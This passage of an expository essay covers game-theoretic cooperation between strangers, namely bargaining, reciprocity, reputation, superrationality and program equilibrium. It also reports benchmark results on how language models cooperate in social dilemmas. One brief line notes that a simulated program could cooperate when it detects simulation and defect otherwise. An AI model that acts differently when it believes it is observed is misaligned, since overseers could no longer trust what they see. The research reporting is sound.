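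The constitution raised how often Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms from 18% to 35%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate by only 3 percentage points. A different constitution, which left out aliens and simulations and covered only how to choose policies that agents in general could adopt, raised Gemini's rate by 25 points. Gemini may therefore have been responding more to the general reasoning than to the idea of a host.

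Most of these results come from only three runs per model, and they can't show whether a host exists. But even without a constitution, Claude models leaned towards human welfare and GPT models towards reducing suffering, although all of them had learned from large amounts of human writing. This is a small reason to doubt that advanced minds will come to share the same values without trying to agree.

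### Bargaining when values are private

Two agents that both approve of trade still have to agree on a price. Suppose one craft has a canister of water to sell, and the other can pay in units of energy. The canister could be worth anything from 0 to 100 units to each of them, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only what the canister is worth to itself.

Say the canister is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, so that any price in between would help both. The seller names one price, p, which the buyer can accept or refuse. From the seller's point of view, the chance that the buyer accepts is (100 − p) ÷ 100, so its expected gain is

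(p − 40) × (100 − p) ÷ 100

The seller's expected gain is highest at a price of 70. If the buyer refuses that price, both can lose a deal that would have helped them. If sellers always set prices this way, a sale takes place in 25% of meetings, although it would benefit both sides in 50%.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can guarantee that a buyer and a seller will make every deal that would benefit both. The proof applies when their private values are independent and come from overlapping ranges, and when both act in their own interest, can refuse to take part and receive no outside money.

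However, honest reporting has to be subsidized. Suppose both craft report their values and trade if the buyer's value is higher. The buyer pays the seller's reported value, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither can gain by lying, because its report affects whether they trade but not the price it pays or receives, so every beneficial deal goes ahead. But if the seller's value is 40 and the buyer's is 60, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 60, and someone else has to provide the other 20.

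The subsidy averages about 17 units per meeting over all possible values, as much as the two craft gain from trading. They couldn't raise it by charging an entry fee, because a seller that values its water at 100 has nothing to gain and would refuse to pay. Two strangers with no authority over them have nobody else to provide it.

For this example, Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best that any procedure can do without a subsidy. The craft trade only if the buyer values the canister at least 25 units more than the seller does. They trade in 28% of meetings and obtain 84% of the possible gains. One procedure that achieves this has both name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48, so this deal still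 fails.

The theorem does not apply if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values don't overlap. If the water is worth at most 40 to any seller and at least 60 to any buyer, both will always accept a price of 50. Strangers should therefore start by trading things that one clearly has too much of and the other clearly lacks.

They could also fix a price before either says anything about its values. With the original range of 0 to 100 and a fixed price of 50, each craft only has to say yes or no. Neither can gain by lying, because its answer can't change the price. They trade in 25% of meetings and obtain 75% of the possible gains. The best procedure obtains more, but it requires each craft to know how likely the other's possible values are, and strangers generally don't know that.

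Two craft that can't haggle could use a focal point as their exchange rate, and the obvious one is one canister for one canister. That may be a bad rate if metal is much scarcer than water, but a craft that would lose by the trade can refuse it. Both would accept it at the standard payoffs, though they would still need a reason to carry out the deal, such as the prospect of another trade.

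## When does returning good for good pay in repeated dealings?

Returning good for good pays when another meeting is likely enough that losing a partner's future help outweighs the gain from cheating now. Suppose two spacecraft exchange canisters repeatedly, and after each exchange there is a probability δ of another. Each craft cooperates until the other betrays it, and defects from then on. At the standard payoffs, a craft whose partner has always cooperated can compare two plans:

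keep cooperating: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − δ)

defect: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more. Defecting gains the craft 1 point now but loses it 1 point in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ ÷ (1 − δ), which is 1 when δ is 1/2 and 9 when δ is 0.9.

A stronger temptation raises the threshold. In general, δ must be at least

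(lone defection − mutual cooperation) ÷ (lone defection − mutual defection)

where each term is the payoff to the agent that is choosing. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.6.

Above the threshold, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is constant defection, because neither craft gains by cooperating alone. According to the folk theorem, which Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) describe in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if δ is high enough and each player gets at least what mutual defection would give it. These outcomes include very unequal terms as well as fair ones. Suppose one craft always releases its canister and the other releases only three out of five. They average 1.2 and 2.4 points per round, respectively. The first craft might accept this, since mutual defection would give it only 1.

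### When the partner may be a defector

A craft that meets a stranger doesn't know whether its cooperation will be wasted. Suppose the stranger cooperates until betrayed with probability q, and otherwise always defects. If δ is 0.9, the craft can expect these totals:

| | Stranger is a reciprocator | Stranger always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 20 | 9 |
| Always defect | 12 | 10 |

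Opening with cooperation gains 8 points against a reciprocator and loses 1 against a defector. It is at least as good as constant defection when 8q ≥ 1 − q, so q has to be at least 1/9. For any δ, the condition is

q ≥ (1 − δ) ÷ δ

The craft needs to be certain that the other agent will reciprocate if δ is 1/2, but a probability of 50% is enough if δ is 2/3, and about 1% is enough if δ is 0.99. Strangers who expect a long relationship therefore have reason to start by cooperating even if they doubt that the other will reciprocate. The calculation leaves out exploiters that cooperate at first to win trust.

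### What the calculation assumes

The partners must expect to meet again without knowing which meeting will be the last. If selfish partners know which meeting is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, which can remove their reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Two craft that will meet only once can create some repetition by dividing their canisters into small portions and trading one at a time. A selfish craft would still want to keep its last portion, but that portion would be small.

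Each agent must also recognise its partner and remember their past dealings, as Axelrod (1984) points out in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. A craft that could change its appearance might betray a partner, leave, and come back as a stranger.

Reciprocators also have to see what their partners do, but they needn't catch every defection. If a craft notices each defection with probability d, its partner still does best to cooperate when d is at least (1 − δ) ÷ δ. When δ is 0.9, noticing one defection in nine is enough.

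Punishment works only on a partner that loses something when cooperation ends, and a much stronger agent may lose nothing. Both sides also have to agree on which moves count as cooperation. If one craft vents gas as a gift and the other takes it for an attack, the second will retaliate. The first will then take this as an unprovoked betrayal and retaliate in turn.

### Tit for Tat and Axelrod's tournaments

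A reciprocator doesn't have to punish forever. Tit for Tat, which copies its partner's last move, has the same threshold of 1/2. A craft that defects once against Tit for Tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 1 point now. In the next round it cooperates while its partner defects, so it gets 0 instead of 2. Defecting therefore gains nothing if 2δ is at least 1.

Tit for Tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and had the 14 entries play each other and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, and it won. Axelrod circulated the results, invited new entries and received more than 60 from six countries. Some were attempts to improve on Tit for Tat, but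 Rapoport entered it again and it won again.

Tit for Tat can't outscore its partner in any single match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. It won the tournaments by doing fairly well with many different partners. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated when its partner defected, returned to cooperation when its partner did, didn't try to outdo its partner, and was easy for other players to understand.

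Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The conditions favoured Tit for Tat. Many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and designed programs that resembled it or worked well with it, and programs cooperated 75% of the time on average.

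Tit for Tat did less well against a more varied set of strategies. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, finished only 16th. Most of the top programs had learned to play through automated training. They cooperated with each other but seemed to exploit weaker programs. An agent of unknown origin could be as sophisticated as these programs, so Axelrod's results are limited evidence that Tit for Tat would be the best way to treat it.

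### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for Tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose two craft both use it, and craft A once fails to release its canister because a valve sticks:

| Round | Craft A | Craft B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 3, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 3, 0 |

They continue to alternate until there is another mistake, and each averages 1.5 points instead of 2. The next mistake might restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If ε is the chance that a craft makes the opposite of its intended move, the long-run rate of cooperation, p, satisfies

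p = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

The only solution is p = 1/2, however small ε is. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but don't prevent it, though the delay may be enough if the craft expect to meet just ten times.

When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1% chance of going wrong, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and Tit for Tat lost first place. Borufsen's program, which had rules for escaping from alternating defections, came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. The comparison is a little unfair, because the original entrants had no reason to prepare for mistakes. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a stronger effect in evolving populations, where any rate of mistakes removed the advantage that repetition gave to cooperation among agents that respond to a partner's last move by a fixed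 rule.

A reciprocator can limit the damage by forgiving some defections. Generous Tit for Tat always returns cooperation but also cooperates after a defection with some probability f. If it forgives too often, however, an exploiter benefits. Defecting gains the exploiter 1 point now, and lowers the chance that its partner cooperates in the next round by 1 − f. That cooperation is worth 2 points, so defection is deterred if 2δ(1 − f) is at least 1. If δ is 0.9, the highest safe value of f is about 44%, or slightly less when mistakes are possible. With a 1% chance of a mistake on each move, two such craft would do as follows in the long run:

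| Defections forgiven | Rate of cooperation | Would an exploiter gain by defecting? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No |
| 10% | 92% | No |
| 33% | 97% | No |
| 50% | 98% | Yes |
| All | 99% | Yes |

Forgiving one defection in ten is enough to prevent most of the damage from mistakes. Generous strategies can also do well when no mistakes occur. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from a later tournament to Axelrod's second tournament, two generous versions of reciprocity came first and third, while Tit for Tat came fourth.

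In another proposed strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats its last move if it got at least the payoff for mutual cooperation, and otherwise switches. After a mistake, two such players defect together once and then return to cooperation, which makes the strategy successful in many evolutionary simulations. But it is too lenient at the standard payoffs, because a deliberate defection gains 1 point now and loses only 1 in the next round, if there is one.

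Forgiveness also makes it less risky to begin with a defection. A craft that meets Tit for Tat could defect in the first round, see that its partner cooperated, and then make amends. If δ is 0.9 and the partner either plays Tit for Tat or always defects, this plan is better than opening with cooperation when the chance of Tit for Tat is below 56%. But if both craft try it, each sees the other defect and concludes that it has met a constant defector. Reciprocators could discourage the plan by forgiving an opening defection less readily than a later one, but they would lose some good partners whose first move was a mistake.

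### The golden rule without conditions

An agent could instead apply the golden rule to every move, and always cooperate because it would always like its partner to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) compares this strategy with others by measuring how strongly each responds to a partner's last move. The degree of reciprocity, r, is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates minus the chance of cooperating after it defects:

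| Strategy | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Generous Tit for Tat, forgiving one third | 100% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Tit for Tat | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Unconditional cooperation has the same r as constant defection, because neither gives a selfish partner any reason to cooperate. At the standard payoffs, a selfish partner does best to cooperate only if r is at least 1 ÷ (2δ), which is 0.56 when δ is 0.9. Over an expected ten rounds, an exploiter would get 30 points from an unconditional cooperator, who would get none. When both partners are kind, unconditional cooperation has only a small advantage, since mistakes reduce the cooperation rate to 99% between unconditional cooperators and 97% between generous reciprocators.

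The golden rule seems more useful for choosing a whole strategy than a single move. An agent can ask how it would want others to treat it after a mistake, and how it would want them to treat an agent that kept cheating. Most agents that sometimes err would want some forgiveness, and most that others could exploit would want forgiveness to have limits, which leads to something like Generous Tit for Tat.

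### How well theory predicts human play

Rossetti and Hilbe compared these models with experiments on people and found that the models are good at predicting when people cooperate. As expected, people cooperate more when another round is more likely, when mutual cooperation is worth more, and when the temptation to defect is weaker. They also cooperate more when cooperation would be the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until betrayed. At the standard payoffs, the formula for q shows that this requires a δ of at least 2/3, although cooperation becomes possible at 1/2.

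The models are much worse at predicting which strategies people use when they don't know which round will be the last. Simulations often favour win-stay, lose-shift, but few people seem to play it. Most appear to use a version of Tit for Tat, always defect, or cooperate until betrayed. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that win-stay, lose-shift may be hard to understand because it returns to cooperation only after both sides have defected.

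When mistakes are possible, people look further back and become more lenient. In one experiment, players said they gave their partners the benefit of the doubt after a first defection and retaliated only after several.

Researchers also have trouble identifying a player's strategy when no one defects. If two players cooperate throughout a game, each could be an unconditional cooperator, a Tit for Tat player or one that would never forgive a defection. Similarly, years of successful exchanges between two spacecraft would not show either craft how the other would react to a missed exchange caused by a stuck valve, so they would do well to agree on a signal for mistakes before one happens.

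### Strangers who keep changing partners

If an agent rarely meets the same partner twice, others have to punish it on its victims' behalf. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes this as indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. In a simple version, called image scoring, agents judge each other only by their past moves, so an agent that refuses to help a cheat looks like a cheat itself. Under more complex norms, agents also consider whom the other agent was dealing with.

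Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, worked out what agents need to see for cooperation to last. In their model, agents from a very large population meet at random, and each sees a small random sample of its partner's past actions. A few agents follow fixed habits even when these lower their payoffs, and their presence is enough to undermine some earlier explanations of cooperation. In one, any agent that suffers a betrayal defects against everyone from then on, so the fear of a general collapse deters cheating. But if a large population always contains a few habitual defectors, everyone has reason to think the collapse has already begun.

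Heller and Mohlin found a rule that can survive. Agents cooperate with a partner whose sample shows no defections, defect if it shows two or more, and sometimes defect if it shows exactly one. Whether the rule works depends on the payoffs and on what the sample contains:

| What agents see of at least two past meetings | When cooperation can last | At the standard payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's own moves | Defecting gains less against a cooperator than against a defector | Equal, a borderline case |
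| Only whether both sides cooperated | Defecting gains less than half of what a cooperating victim loses | Exactly half, so the result doesn't apply |
| Both sides' moves | The same | The same |
| The partner's moves against cooperators | In every Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes |

Suppose agents see only whether a past meeting went well. A lone defector gains 1 point and its victim loses 2, so to deter defection, each defection must provoke at least half a defection in return, on average. But the victim's record looks as bad as the defector's, so both provoke half a defection, and each defection leads to one more. If the gain were any larger relative to the loss, defection would spread through the whole population. If it were smaller, defection would die out and cooperation could last. This would be the case if a canister were worth 2.5 to its receiver instead of 2, because the gain would then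 be less than half the loss.

When agents see only their partner's own moves, the standard payoffs are again on the boundary, because defecting gains 1 whatever the other side does. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation can be an equilibrium in this case, but only defection is evolutionarily stable, meaning that any small group that switched to another strategy would do worse.

The most reliable record leaves out how an agent treated defectors. Agents can then refuse to help a defector without harming their own reputation. A community of spacecraft could record only how each craft treated partners that cooperated. It would still need honest records and a way to stop defectors from taking new identities.

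Reputation can also support cooperation in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that all the stable ways of doing this in its model share a rule it summarises as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Current language models tend to be too forgiving when they judge reputations, and may fail to prevent exploitation in the long run.

### Four mechanisms tested on language models

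Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition and reputation with two other ways of supporting cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, and gave the moves neutral names so that the models couldn't simply recall a familiar strategy. The models played four games:

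- A Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs.
- A public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to contribute 1 point to a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both sellers get the lower one, plus $2 for the cheaper seller and minus $2 for the other, so each wants to undercut its rival.
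- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the proceeds.

With repetition, the models played the same partner with δ at 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round and saw either the current partner's recent meetings or a wider record that also included the meetings of that partner's past partners.

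The third mechanism was a mediator with a public plan, and players could let it decide for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both craft if both use it. If only one uses it, the mediator defects for that one. A craft therefore never does worse by using the mediator than by choosing for itself.

The fourth was a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. Suppose each craft that cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out. A lone defector is left with 1 point and the other gets 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

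Tewolde and colleagues proved that all these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, given enough rounds and enough information about the past. In practice, they had very different effects. In this table, 0% means the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
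| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, wider record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most games. Repetition raised the average to 59%, but it had much less effect in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, where several models defected in the first round.

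Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. The wider record reduced cooperation further, perhaps because the models handled long histories poorly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs may also have contributed, since they are on Heller and Mohlin's boundary when agents see both sides' moves.

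Contracts did better than mediation partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use a mediator that would have helped them. In most games, at least one proposed mediator or contract won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so the group usually needed only one good proposal.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The average fell to 2% without a mechanism, but rose to 99% with repetition and to 100% with mediation or contracts. They couldn't run this test for reputation. The result suggests that repetition can work very well once the weaker players are gone, although the models all knew the payoffs and had probably learned about similar games in training. They ran each combination of players only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single pairs.

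Strangers may not be able to use mediation or contracts, the two most effective mechanisms. Mediation needs a third party that both sides trust to follow its published plan. A contract needs someone to enforce it and a form of payment that both sides value. Reputation requires a community that keeps accurate records, while repetition needs only the two agents.

Two spacecraft might replace the mediator with a machine that both can inspect, such as a lock that opens only when both canisters are inside. Neither would have to trust the other's intentions, but each would have to understand the machine well enough to be sure the other has no hidden way to open it.

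## Can agents that reason alike cooperate in a single meeting?

Agents that reason alike may be able to cooperate in a single meeting, because each can expect the other to make the same choice it does. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Two spacecraft that exchange canisters once have no future dealings to protect and no court to enforce a contract. A selfish evidential reasoner would still cooperate with its own copy, and superrationality applies similar reasoning to agents that are not copies.

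### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983, Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote a column for *Scientific American*, sent a letter to twenty friends. Each had to choose one move, cooperate or defect, and play it against the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, $19. He told them not to consult anyone and to care only about their own winnings.

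Hofstadter argues for cooperating by comparing the choice to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the game, all players who reason correctly will make the same move. They will each get $57 if they all cooperate or $19 if they all defect, so a player who sees this will cooperate.

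Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter thought some cooperators had the wrong reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in a magazine as a defector. Scott Buresh followed the argument part of the way. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and expected six or seven cooperators. Then he defected to profit from them. He had predicted the others' choices from his initial inclination rather than from his final decision.

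Superrational players must also trust the others to be rational, and trust that the others do the same, so a small doubt can grow. In a game Hofstadter calls Wolf's Dilemma, twenty people each sit alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining has the higher expected payoff as long as each of the others is less than about 11% likely to push. But a player who wavers will suspect that the others are wavering too, which is a further reason to push. Hofstadter thinks clever players may be more prone to this kind of doubt.

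Agents that reason alike don't always act alike. Suppose two craft want the only berth at a station, and neither can dock if both try. If they follow the same fixed rule, they will both try or both stay away. If each flips its own coin and tries only on heads, one of them will dock half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, chance doesn't help. If both craft cooperate with probability x, each expects 1 + x points at the standard payoffs, which is highest when both always cooperate.

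### The causal objection

Sidney Nagel, another of the friends, wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over the decision, but he could not justify cooperating. His choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the other moves as fixed, and then defecting paid more. This is the standard objection from causal decision theory.

Hofstadter uses an analogy with a division problem. Suppose other people have worked out 507 ÷ 13 and sealed their answers in envelopes. You are about to seal your own answer, 49, when you find a mistake and change it to 39. Your correction doesn't change what is in the other envelopes, but you now expect them to contain 39. Similarly, an argument that convinces you to defect has probably convinced the other players too. You therefore can't expect to exploit someone who thinks exactly as you do, because they will also defect.

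The arithmetic analogy gives a reason to expect everyone to reach the same answer, but it doesn't determine which answer that is. A causal theorist can agree that all rational players will choose alike, and add that they will all defect. On this view, rational players could never all have cooperated, so it doesn't matter that they would have preferred that outcome. Hofstadter has to treat universal cooperation and universal defection as both possible until the player has finished reasoning. In *Superrationality*, Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory, but infers the principle that in a symmetric game, a player should reason as if they also controlled the other player's policy.

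Leslie (1991) defends something close to this for exact doubles. If a perfect double lives in another half of the universe, then throwing a stone here guarantees that the double throws one there. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done. But two spacecraft with different makers are not exact doubles, so they would need to know how much similarity is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, human twins do cooperate more than strangers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nothing suggests that they follow this reasoning.

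### How much similarity is enough

At the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers a craft's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation is worth 2. If the craft treats its own choice as evidence, cooperating therefore pays when

P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(other cooperates | I defect) > 1/2

This condition gives different thresholds for two common ways of measuring similarity.

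One measure is the probability p that the other makes the same move, on the assumption that it otherwise makes the opposite one. As for an evidential reasoner facing its copy, cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above 3/4. For other payoffs, the threshold is

p > (lone defection − victim's payoff) ÷ (lone defection − victim's payoff + mutual cooperation − mutual defection)

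The other measure is the probability b that, if one craft changes its plan, the other follows the same line of thought and changes too. If both plan to defect, a craft that switches to cooperation expects 2b, compared with 1 for keeping to the plan, so switching is better when b is above 1/2. If both plan to cooperate, a craft that switches to defection expects b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b. When b is above 1/2, this is less than the 2 it would expect from keeping to the plan.

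| How the other behaves | Chance it cooperates if the craft cooperates | Chance it cooperates if the craft defects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with probability p, otherwise does the opposite | p | 1 − p | 2p − 1 |
| Planned to defect, follows a change with probability b | b | 0 | b |
| Planned to cooperate, follows a change with probability b | 1 | 1 − b | b |

The thresholds differ because the two scales have different zero points. A partner that ignores the craft's reasoning and tosses a coin has a b of 0 but a p of 1/2, because it still matches the craft's move half the time. A partner that follows the craft's reasoning half the time and otherwise tosses a coin has a b of 1/2 and a p of 3/4. Both thresholds therefore describe the same strength of connection. An agent told only that its partner is "70% similar" should defect if the number is p and cooperate if it is b.

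Two agents may also agree often without any connection between them. If each independently defects 90% of the time, they will make the same move 82% of the time. Neither agent's choice is evidence about the other's, so neither should cooperate on this basis. Before relying on past agreement, a craft has to check whether the other also matches its unusual choices.

### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer proposed a related idea in 2010, called Kantian equilibrium after Kant's categorical imperative. Samoylenko's *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that judge an action by what would happen if the relevant others followed the same rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation passes this test because a joint change to defection would lower each payoff from 2 to 1. Mutual defection fails because the reverse change would raise each payoff.

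A superrational agent cooperates because it expects the other to do the same. A Kantian agent can cooperate without that expectation, so others can exploit it. Samoylenko gave language models Kantian instructions in a game about sharing limited computing resources. The models could reproduce Kantian reasoning to some extent, but the results depended on how the instructions described that reasoning.

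Kundu and colleagues connect Kantian equilibrium to ordinary equilibrium through b. An agent assumes that it changes its plan alone when b is 0, as in an ordinary equilibrium, and that everyone changes together when b is 1. For values between 0 and 1, some games have no stable plan that both agents could share. Suppose two sellers in the Traveler's Dilemma can name prices from $2 to $5, and b is 0.45. If both plan to ask $5, a seller that switches to $4 expects 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 4 = $5.10 instead of $5. If both plan to ask $2, a seller that switches to $5 expects 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 5 = $2.25 instead of $2. Neither plan is stable, and Kundu and colleagues prove that no other shared plan is stable either.

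### Cooperation based on a measure of difference

Agents can use similarity to cooperate without settling the dispute about evidence if their owners choose their policies in advance. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two owners each submit a policy. The policies then receive a credible number that measures how different they are, without seeing each other's code. Submitting a more selfish policy raises this number and so causes the other policy to respond differently, which even a causal reasoner has to take into account.

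In their main example, each policy is a single threshold. A craft cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its threshold. The reported difference is the true distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each craft. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both craft always cooperate. Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.8:

| | Before | After |
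|---|---|---|
| This craft cooperates | 100% | 60% |
| Other craft cooperates | 100% | 80% |
| Change in this craft's payoff from cooperating less | | +0.4 |
| Change at the standard payoffs from the other's response | | −0.4 |

The owner neither gains nor loses, so mutual cooperation is barely an equilibrium. The other craft's cooperation falls half as much as that of the owner's craft, which corresponds to b = 1/2. If a canister were worth 3 to its receiver instead of 2, the owner would lose 0.2 points by lowering its threshold.

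The distribution of the errors also matters. If the errors follow a bell curve and the standard payoffs apply, both owners must choose the same threshold, and it can't be higher than the most likely error, so the craft cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. But in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if the measure satisfies certain natural conditions. Two strangers would then have less to bargain over, though they would still have to agree on the measure.

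With simple learning methods, two randomly initialised policies that each learned to respond to the other generally ended up defecting against each other. Policies that first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation when they then trained against each other.

### Programs that can read each other

A stronger form of the idea lets each program read the other in full. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by open-source AI systems, each with $10,000 to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and doesn't care about the other town's streets. In units of 10,000, each fund gets 4 if both fight global warming and 3 if both clean streets. If only one fights global warming, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. These are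 the standard payoffs with 2 added to each, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma even though they want different things.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a solution called program equilibrium, which builds on work from the 1980s and 1990s. Each owner submits a program that reads the other program before choosing a move. The simplest cooperative program compares the two texts, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each gets 2. If one owner submits a different program, the cooperative program defects and that owner gets at most 1.

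This test is fragile because one extra space in the code would prevent cooperation. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, keeps two such programs from waiting for each other forever. According to the theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, the system can prove the statement.

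If a proof existed that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The proof system can verify this by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, and each program finds that proof and cooperates. The programs need not be identical, but each must search for suitable proofs and have enough time to find them.

An even simpler program cooperates 1% of the time without looking at the other program. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but every level has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so it stops after 100 levels on average. At the standard payoffs, a partner that cooperates with probability c against this program gets

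1 − c + 2 × (0.01 + 0.99c) = 1.02 + 0.98c

Its payoff is highest, at 2, when it always cooperates.

With these methods, a craft needs to find out only whether the other's program will release the canister, so it doesn't have to infer the other's values from its behaviour. But it must be able to read the program, and it must know that this program controls the canister and that nobody can replace it before the exchange. Simulating the program adds further risks, because the unfamiliar code could attack the craft's own computer, and a program that detected the simulation could cooperate there and defect outside it. Showing a program to a stranger is also dangerous, since in RevengeBench language models beat their targets most often when they had the targets' real code.

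### Language models with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models would cooperate based only on a score for how similar the other agent was to them. Nine models played a single Prisoner's Dilemma at the standard payoffs, with instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage from 0 to 100, and collected ten answers from each model at each level. They had to explain that the score described how alike the two agents reasoned about the same strategic problem, because models given a shorter version had interpreted "similar" in at least three ways.

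Six models, including Qwen 3.5 27B, always defected at 0% and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Of the other five, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several levels.

The other three behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. In one answer at 100% similarity, it argued that both players would reason the same way and therefore both defect, which is the causal theorist's reply to Hofstadter. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

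The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points and rarely about the total for both players. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. When models allowed for a partner that didn't match them, they usually assumed it would defect whatever they did, as in the calculation with b. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at 50%, the threshold for b.

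The two measures are easier to tell apart when a partner's cooperation is worth more. Kundu and colleagues raised its value from 2 to 5 and then to 10, which lowered the threshold for b to 20% and then 10%, but the threshold for p only to 60% and then 55%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%, so they seem to have used the score as b. Claude Haiku used p in at least one answer. At 80% similarity, it valued cooperation at 1.6 and defection at 1.4.

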